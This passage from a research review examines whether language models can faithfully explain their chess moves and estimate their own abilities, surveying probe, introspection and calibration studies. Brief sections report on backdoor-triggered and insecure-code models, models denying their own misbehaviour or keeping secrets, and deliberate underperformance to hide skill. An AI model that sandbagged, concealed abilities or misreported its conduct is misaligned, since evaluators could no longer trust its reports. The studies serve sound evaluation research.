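Parfenova also measured the probabilities that open models assign to moves. This bears on the claim of hidden skill because a model can rank the right move first without stating or explaining it. The prompt gave the FEN and asked for the best move in a notation that names the starting and finishing squares. Each move's score was its log probability given this prompt.

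On the 200 puzzles, each model scored a shortlist of legal moves that included the solution and Stockfish's choice. Qwen2.5 32B ranked the solution first in 24.5% of the puzzles and Llama 3.1 70B in 28.5%. Both ranked it in the top three in slightly more than half. When Qwen scored every legal move on 50 of the puzzles, it ranked the solution first in only 16% to 18% of them.

These results count against the idea that such models usually represent the right move internally but fail to state it. However, a FEN gives the model no game to continue, and people who believe in hidden skill expect it to appear when the model is continuing a game. A fairer test would score the same moves after giving the model the full move list of the game each puzzle came from.

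The probabilities also show that explanations can influence a move. When Qwen read GPT-4.1-mini's full explanation first, it ranked GPT-4.1-mini's move first in 40% to 60% of the puzzles, compared with 8% to 10% without it, but it did not become better at finding the solution. Text unrelated to the position evidently affected Qwen too, since the solution was in its top three 42% of the time, but only 26% of the time after it read a brief explanation from a different puzzle.

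So reasoning that a model writes before it moves can make the move better or worse. This makes such reasoning more likely to be faithful than an explanation the model adds afterwards, though the move may still depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

### Stating a rule learned from examples

A chess move can have many reasons, and nobody knows in advance which one a model used. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by using tasks that follow a simple rule. The model read strings of five words or numbers labelled "True" or "False" according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". It then had to label new strings and, separately, state the rule.

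Some of the new strings were designed to catch a model that had learned a slightly different rule. For example, "fro g" does not count as "frog". The table shows each model's average results on the three rules it applied best to ordinary strings.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels ordinary strings correctly | 99.0% | 100% |
| Labels altered strings correctly | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| Picks the rule from two options | 44.8% | 100% |
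| States the rule in its own words | 7.3% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 applied rules that it could not state, or even recognise in a test where guessing would have been right half the time. This version of GPT-3 was a completion model, so it may have failed because it was bad at answering questions. Sherburn and colleagues therefore trained it further until it labelled more than 90% of both kinds of string correctly for ten rules. It still stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations of other rules helped with only three of the ten.

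Sherburn and colleagues gave GPT-3 two options to choose from as well as an open question, which makes theirs a more sensitive test of verbal report than most of the chess comparisons. It is less clear that GPT-3 was using the rule it failed to state. When they left one type of altered string out of the training, GPT-3 did not always handle that type well. With Markdown formatting, for instance, it scored above 90% on only three of the ten rules. It may have learned a rough rule with a list of exceptions, in which case the simple rule would not accurately describe what it did. Training it to produce only "True" and "False" may also have made it worse at writing explanations.

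GPT-4's success does not prove that its explanations were faithful either. It had the labelled examples when it stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them without drawing on the process it had used to label the strings. Sherburn and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that its method clearly differed from its explanation. One path through the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

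The schoolbook method also gives 95, so nobody could have found the mismatch by checking the arithmetic. The tracing method uses a simplified copy of the model, so its account of the two paths is approximate. Even so, the explanation describes how people add, not what the researchers found inside the model. This is not surprising, because the model learned to add by predicting answers and learned to explain addition from text that people wrote. Models also learn to play chess and to explain it from different texts, so their explanations of moves could be wrong in the same way.

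In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found more accurate reports. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which the riskier gamble was always chosen but never described as risky. The model then described its attitude with words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code, without any mention of this habit, also rated their code as less secure. The questions included no examples of the models' behaviour, so the models could not have inferred their habits from the prompt, as GPT-4 could with Sherburn's rules.

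GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3, but Betley and colleagues also gave it an easier task. A preference for risk affects many kinds of answer, and a rough description of it is easy to get right. Stating one of Sherburn's rules requires the exact word and the exact condition. Betley and colleagues found a similar limit in models trained to behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had such a behavior, but by default they could not state the trigger.

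Models could also produce these accurate reports without examining themselves. Training a model to choose risky gambles may make it write like a risk-taker in general, including when it describes itself. The description would be true because the same training produced both the choices and the words. Describing a habit also does not explain a particular choice. A model trained on attacking chess might describe itself as aggressive and still be unable to explain why it sacrificed a bishop on move 20.

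### Knowing and saying that a problem has no solution

Two studies from 2026 offer accounts of how a model's statements can differ from its knowledge. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied unsolvable maths problems. In one example, a licence plate's two letters must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1170 without mentioning the contradiction.

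The researchers used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. They trained two linear probes on the activations of each of seven open models. The knowledge probe predicts whether a problem is solvable, and the verbalization probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable. The knowledge probe classified the licence plate problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

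Each linear probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the cosine measures how far two directions agree:

cos(K, V) = (K · V) / (|K| |V|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from 0.26 in Llama to 0.65 in the largest Qwen model, so the two directions were only partly aligned. If the knowledge probe detects information the model has, a model can represent a problem as unsolvable and still give a supposed solution.

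The knowledge probe may partly measure something other than the model's judgment of whether a problem is solvable. Given a random pair of one solvable and one unsolvable problem, it scored them in the right order 66% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. But removing a sentence or inserting a contradiction can leave clues in the wording, and a probe could learn these even if the model never judged the problem. Villuri and colleagues found this kind of shortcut when they tested probes on logic problems.

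Xiros and colleagues also conclude that invented solutions come mainly from changes in verbalization, because the difference between responses that invent a solution and responses that decline to give one is larger along the verbalization direction than along the knowledge direction. But the verbalization probe learned its direction by separating those two kinds of response, so that direction should separate them better than the knowledge direction does. They also find that a hint that the problem might be unsolvable changes the verbalization probe's output more often than the knowledge probe's. This finding has the same problem, because the hint changed the responses and the verbalization probe predicts responses.

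Changing the activations is a better test than reading them. When the researchers pushed the activations of the smaller Qwen model along these directions, it declined more unsolvable problems. But strong pushes also made it decline up to about 80% of the solvable ones, compared with 1% normally. The researchers largely avoided this by pushing only when the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. That makes the method more useful but weaker as evidence, because much of the separation between solvable and unsolvable problems then comes from the probe.

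In Llama and Gemma, the probes could read both directions, but pushing along either one did not change how many problems the models declined, so the directions did not control the response. At most, the study shows that separate directions explain the gap in the Qwen models.

### Information that a model can put into words

The other account comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They compare the function of this part of the model with that of the brain's workspace and take no position on whether models have experiences.

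Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a piece of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. A model computes in a series of layers. If h(ℓ, t) is its activity at layer ℓ and token t, the lens uses the average

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over a thousand texts and over that token and every later one, t′. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would change the activity in the final layer, which determines the model's next word. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally able to say from what it happens to be about to say. The result is a pattern of activity for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that a few of these patterns can describe the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

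The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". The J-space also contains reasoning steps that the model does not write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for ant, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the pattern this way produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

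Two other experiments compared how a model uses information with how it reports it. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

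However, the replacement covered only the words of the question. "Spanish" was still in the J-space at the words of the passage, which may be why the model continued in Spanish.

The other experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the replacement everywhere. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the J-space. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers did appear there. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The replacement had nothing to change while the model was continuing the text, so the more important finding is that the model kept to the line length without having it in the J-space.

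The line-break result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a model use information without the representations it needs to report it. The comparison involves the same model and the same fact, and it doesn't depend on chess or grammar. Supporters of hidden skill can cite this result, but the model could also report the line length when asked, so the information was not permanently unavailable for report. The question brought the information into the J-space, which fits the view that what a model can report depends heavily on how it is asked.

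A correct report is also weak evidence of how the model acted. The number 46 appeared in the J-space only when the task called for it, so the model's answer of 46 does not show that it used that number to break its lines. Similarly, a chess model might correctly say that a pawn blocks its knight after choosing its move in some other way.

Addition may be a similar case. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by a routine outside its J-space, it has nothing there to describe and may instead repeat what people write about addition. Nobody has shown this. In a longer calculation, some steps may be reportable. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space, in that order, before the answer. The model could perhaps report those results faithfully, even if it could not say how it had added 4 and 17.

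The lens mainly finds ideas that correspond to a single token, and "black pawn on d7" probably needs several. The lens could therefore miss a fact about the board even when that fact is in a form the model can report.

Anthropic was also studying its own models, and it invited outside experts to comment. They included Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work and who commented in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their comments are valuable scrutiny but not an independent repetition of the experiments.

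### QUEEN, a model built to play and explain

If an ordinary language model can't reliably explain its chess moves, developers can build one designed to explain them. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) presents QUEEN, which joins a chess network to a language model. The chess network is a version of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead but produces no text. The language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and had little or no chess training.

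Connections between Leela and the language model let the language model read Leela's internal activity as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these connections on questions about the board, without changing either original model. The early questions were about which piece was on a square or what was on a file. Later ones were about legal moves, and then about the position after up to eight moves. A program generated and checked all the answers.

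The model needed training on questions about the board before it could use the knowledge in the chess network Leela. After that training, it learned to write explanations from examples by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that stage its first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. A version that skipped the questions did so in only 1.3%, although it was also connected to Leela.

Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, the model wrote an explanation with three suggested moves, then analysed the position after each move. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish helped filter out bad moves, and the combined explanations then became the training data for the next round.

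Bhaskar and colleagues estimated the ratings from 32 games per model against eight chess engines and tied them to the Lichess scale.

| Model | Estimated rating |
| --- | --- |
| QUEEN before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| QUEEN after the seven rounds | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

For comparison, the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. With a sample of only 32 games, the margin of error would be about 120 points either way, assuming evenly matched opponents and no draws. The order of Gemini and Sol is therefore uncertain, but QUEEN clearly leads both. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it does not fully support the claim that QUEEN surpasses all frontier models. However, Astra's rating is close to Gemini's on ChessBenchLLM, which uses a separate scale.

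The evaluation tests the quality of QUEEN's explanations, not whether they are faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues use the playing rating to measure accuracy, and they also check the continuation that each explanation predicts. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8% of QUEEN's predicted continuations contained no serious mistake, compared with 66.9% for Gemini and 65.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also graded the text of the explanations from 1 to 5. For the use of chess ideas, it gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61.

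Even a model built to explain its moves can therefore play far better than it explains. Sol, the grader, may favour its own style and is a weaker player than the model it graded, but Bhaskar and colleagues also think the low score reflects a real weakness. They think false claims about tactical ideas can remain when the analyses are combined and then enter the next round of training.

They do test whether QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and then invents reasons for it, which is one way its explanations could be unfaithful. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's 53.8% of the time, so QUEEN does not always copy Leela. But when several moves are almost equally good, a small disturbance is enough to change the choice, and the reasons QUEEN gives need not be the cause. In one abridged example, the explanation gives the best move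 before the analysis of the opponent's reply, so that written analysis cannot have led to the choice.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) offers a more practical test of a chess description: whether a player who reads it plays better. Two language models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, described Stockfish's plans for 100 puzzles. The same models then tried to solve the puzzles using these descriptions, including against replies other than the expected one. The descriptions helped, but usually less than the engine's plan written as a plain tree of moves. Lists of chess ideas without concrete moves usually helped little. Testing QUEEN's explanations this way would measure their usefulness without relying on Sol's opinion, but a useful explanation may still not describe what chose the move. A coach, for example, can give useful reasons for a move that a player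 chose on instinct.

QUEEN's design would allow a direct test of faithfulness, because the position reaches the language model through Leela. Researchers could remove a piece from Leela's internal record, much as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT, and see whether the move and the explanation change together. If the move changed but the explanation still relied on the removed piece, the explanation would not be describing what chose the move.

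## Whether a model's estimate of its own ability can be trusted

The easiest way to find out whether a model can do something is to ask it. If its answers were reliable, evaluators could skip much of the prompting, sampling and training they use to elicit abilities. A model's estimate of its own ability is also easier to check than its explanation of a move.

### Being right and having privileged access

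Suppose a chat model estimates its chess rating at about 1300, and a long series of games gives it a rating of 1310. The estimate is right, but it may have come from posts about how well similar models play. Someone who had read those posts could have made the same guess without using the model.

A model has privileged access if it can correctly predict something about itself that an outside observer with the same information could not. To show this, researchers have to compare the model's prediction of its own behaviour with an outsider's. The outsider can be another model or a simple rule based on how such models usually perform.

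Whether a model's estimate reflects its own ability or only what is typical of language models matters most when the model is unusual. When Dynomight tested 13 models at chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than the rest. A guess based on how language models usually play would have been roughly right for the other twelve and badly wrong for that one. Evaluators looking for hidden skills are trying to find such exceptions, and an estimate based only on what is typical will miss them.

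### Models trained to predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, and trained other models on the same facts about the first model's answers. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the other models predicted them, so it seemed to have information that the training data did not supply. The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

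Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise two objections. First, the models showed strong signs of self-knowledge only after special training, so the experiment is weak evidence about models as people normally use them. Second, only one of the two models is answering questions about itself, but the models can also differ in many other ways. For example, having different training data or learning different things from the same examples could make one of them better at this task.

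A model could also succeed simply by working out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and reading off the second character. Another model would work out a different answer and get the character wrong. This may count as privileged access, but it would not help a model estimate how often it blunders in rook endings, because no single answer contains that information.

### A comparison with near-identical models

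Song and colleagues designed a stricter test and ran it on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training them further. For each pair of sentences, they measured how strongly a model preferred the first one by its string probabilities:

D = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

They then used metalinguistic prompts to ask the model about the same sentences, and measured its preference between the two possible answers, M, in the same way. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow model B's:

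r(M_A, D_A) > r(M_A, D_B),

where r is the correlation across sentence pairs. This should hold even when B is almost a copy of A. Some of the models were near-copies, differing only in the random numbers that started their training.

On 294 pairs of sentences about which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The correlation was about the same with the probabilities of similar models, and only 0.03 lower with those of unrelated models. After accounting for how similar two models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result, even with random sequences of words, where there was no right answer to lead all the models to the same choice.

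This null result does not rule out privileged access. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a different result. Their comparison could also miss a real effect. Suppose that a model's answers consist of its own preferences plus random error, and that its preferences correlate with those of a near-copy at s. Then

r(M_A, D_B) = r(M_A, D_A) × s.

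In an invented example, the model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers correlate with those probabilities at 0.20, and s is 0.98. The answers will then correlate with the near-copy's probabilities at 0.196. The model's advantage of 0.004 is too small to detect, and allowing for similarity would remove it, because it is exactly what the difference in similarity predicts.

Unrelated models are a better test because their preferences differ more. The drop of only 0.03 suggests that the answers depended mostly on what the models had in common.

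### Predicting behaviour across many situations

An evaluator usually wants to know how a model will behave across a range of situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior across each of nine evaluations. These measured, for example, how often a model lies under pressure, abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or answers exam questions correctly. The study tested twelve models from six companies, a total that counts three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without.

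Each evaluation measures a model's rate in several conditions, such as the 57 subjects of the exam questions. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with those rates. A prediction that was the same in every condition scored zero.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Exam questions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, given a description and asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
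| The model, given a description and asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model, shown the test items and asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, shown the test items and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models, shown the test items and asked about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Plain self-report was almost useless. Seeing the test items helped, but the models did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves; the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within chance. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves.

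Self-report looks somewhat worse than it is because the +0.35 for other models comes from averaging many predictions, which cancels out some of their random errors. When each model's answers were counted separately, they correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25.

Denial can also make a model's estimates of itself less accurate. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, models that saw the test items scored +0.06 when asked about themselves and +0.43 when asked about AI agents in general, because they tended to deny that they themselves would ever misbehave. Across the other eight evaluations, both questions averaged about +0.26, so asking models about themselves had no advantage there either.

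The exam questions come closest to a test of ability. The figures there are higher, but they leave little room for privileged access, because the subjects that one model finds hard are mostly hard for the others too. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to a model as

share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation with other models' average results and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For the exam questions the share is about 0.04. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have done better than someone who looked up other models' scores, so its failure to do better is weak evidence that it lacks privileged access.

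An evaluation in which models differ more is a better test. In two measures of how an airline service agent responds when customers press it to break the rules, most of the variation was specific to the model. The question about the model itself scored higher than the general one on both measures, at +0.11 against −0.09 on the first and +0.22 against +0.02 on the second. But other models' answers about themselves scored higher still on the first measure (+0.24) and about the same on the second (+0.21), and each result rests on only seven conditions.

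Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour, following Binder and colleagues. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but training on single answers did not help them predict their general habits. The training also changed their behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a single answer because it computes that answer as it responds, but that it does not compute at any one moment how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

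### Claiming more than a model can do

The correlations show whether a model's estimates are higher where it does better, but not whether they are too high overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both for coding. They gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks, asked for the probability of success on each, and separately had the models attempt the tasks.

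Every model overestimated its success, but most generally gave higher estimates for the tasks they solved than for the ones they failed. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, and estimates a 90% chance of success before each one it solves and 80% before each one it fails. Its average estimate of 85% is far too high, but an evaluator who had seen its earlier results could correctly predict success at 90% and failure at 80%.

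More capable models were not generally better at estimating their own ability, although more capable Claude models were less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding jobs in a row. A job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could decline it. If a model puts its chance of success at p, it expects to earn

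p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars.

The jobs were chosen so that each model could solve about half of them. Taking every job would therefore earn nothing on average, but a model that estimated its chances at 75% would predict average earnings of 50 cents a job.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so they lost money mainly because the estimates were too high. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero.

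Working on a task did not reliably improve the estimates either. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or hand it to a stronger system, instead of asking for a probability. Before any training in self-assessment, two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters chose to attempt virtually all of 722 Python problems, but solved only 56% and 68% of them.

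These models reported that they could do more than they did, but a model with a hidden skill underreports its ability. Similarly, the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets denied knowing facts that they were using. Evaluators therefore cannot correct self-reports just by lowering every claim.

How much a model overclaims also depends on the test, since a model that said it could do a task and then failed in Barkan and colleagues' setup might have succeeded with a better prompt.

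### Which self-assessments predict failure

Two early studies, which Yang and colleagues summarise, helped to establish that asking a model about its own ability can still provide useful information. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models could usefully judge their own answers if the question had the right format. The researchers distinguished the probability that a particular answer is true from the probability that the model knows the answer, which the model can estimate before answering.

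Tian and colleagues (2023) studied chat models trained on human feedback. On several sets of factual questions, the confidence that these models stated in words or numbers could be better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Later studies have repeatedly found that stated confidence is too high.

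More recent work suggests that confidence may not be the best self-rating to ask a model for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability, the effort the task had taken and how pleasant it was. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did.

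Using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This exaggerates the benefit, because the best of seven scales will usually beat confidence partly by luck. But luck does not explain all of the improvement, because effort added information in a statistical model that already included confidence.

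Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence more often worked best on recall. This makes sense, since a model may recall a wrong name as easily as a right one. The tasks included finding checkmate in one move, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues grouped it with mathematics and mainly analyse whole subject areas.

They also tested whether such judgements help a model decide when not to answer. On hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% if it first considered its confidence, 39.4% if it considered the effort required, and 41.5% if it considered confidence, effort and ability together.

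Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best, because it rarely declined the questions it would get wrong. Its ratings helped predict which answers would be right, but it made little use of them. GPT-3 had done the opposite, applying rules that it could not state.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and that the ratings still predicted failure after they allowed for an outside estimate of difficulty. The ratings therefore seem to depend on the model as well as the task, but the researchers do not claim that they show introspection. In the main experiments, the models rated themselves after answering, so they could have judged the answer as any reader would. Testing for privileged access would require giving another model the same question and answer and checking whether its ratings predicted failure equally well.

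### Training a model to judge its ability

Yang and colleagues found that training can make models much better at judging what they can do. They had each model try every training problem five times, and a maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for keeping problems that counted as solvable and handing over the others.

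They scored the decisions on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable problems. On maths, reinforcement learning raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score from 0.53 to 0.80. The models also kept a smaller share of problems as difficulty increased. On a new set of maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest.

Training a model to judge its own ability can damage that ability. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy the correct decision, the models kept on average only about a third of their original accuracy in maths. Such a model's estimate may describe the ability it had before training. Yang and colleagues therefore tested every model's ability again after training, and found that reinforcement learning had left ability almost unchanged.

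They also used the coding problems to check whether the models had learned only which problems are hard for language models in general, with OLMoE, a model from a different family, as the comparison. After controlling for OLMoE's success on each problem, the Qwen3 models' decisions still correlated with their own success at 0.22 to 0.32. Their decisions correlated with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for their own.

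So the decisions were partly specific to the model, unlike most of the self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected. This does not prove privileged access, because OLMoE is very different from Qwen3, and the trained models may have learned what is difficult for Qwen models in general. The training also gave them a record of their own successes and failures, and another model might have learned just as much from that record. Which explanation is right may not matter to an evaluator who only needs accurate predictions.

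Measuring how well a model's sampled answers agree can be almost as informative as the trained judgement. For the 4-billion-parameter model on maths, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the trained judgement. The trained judgement takes less computation, because the model gives it without solving the problem, but measuring agreement requires no special training.

### What "I can" and "I cannot" tell an evaluator

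How much a claim should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often the model makes it when it is true and when it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after "I can" = odds before × P("I can" if it can) / P("I can" if it cannot).

The untrained Qwen3 models answered "I can" to virtually every coding problem, so the fraction was about 1 and an evaluator could learn nothing from the answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were more useful after it was trained on maths. The coding averages that Yang and colleagues report imply that it then answered "I can" to about 96% of the problems it could solve and 65% of those it could not, so the fraction was about 1.5.

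The same model handed over about 35% of the problems it could not solve and only 4% of those it could. When it said "I cannot" by handing over a problem, the odds that it would have failed were therefore about eight times higher. These approximate figures show why the claim a model makes less often can be much better evidence. An evaluator should take notice when a model that nearly always says it can do a task says that it can't.

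A model's statement that it cannot do something is evidence that it will fail a test like the ones it learned from, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. A chat model may say that it cannot play chess without a board because it was trained to be modest, or because people have written that language models play badly. It may still play well from a game record. A success that guessing cannot explain outweighs any number of such denials. When the skill is dangerous, evaluators have another reason not to rely on a denial, because the model might be hiding what it can do.

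Poor self-knowledge would make some ways of hiding ability harder. Barkan and colleagues consider a model that deliberately aims for a score below its ability. To hit that score, the model has to know which questions it would otherwise get right. An overconfident model would deliberately answer some questions wrong and also fail others it expected to get right, so it would score lower than it intended. They think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

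Evaluators can also get more informative self-reports by asking better questions. On the exam subjects, models given only a description scored +0.06 when they estimated their accuracy, but +0.29 when they chose which of two subjects they would do better in. For harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking what AI agents in general would do, because models understate their own bad behaviour. Other models' results, if available, are usually a better guide than the answers to either question, though they can mislead when a model is as unusual as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was at chess.

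A model's estimates of its own ability are most useful for deciding what to test first. An evaluator with 1,000 chess positions and time to test 100 could show the model pairs of positions and ask which it would play better, then test some that it predicts it will play well and some that it predicts it will play badly. The evaluator would grade the moves with an engine and use the results to decide how far to trust the model's judgement of the other 900.
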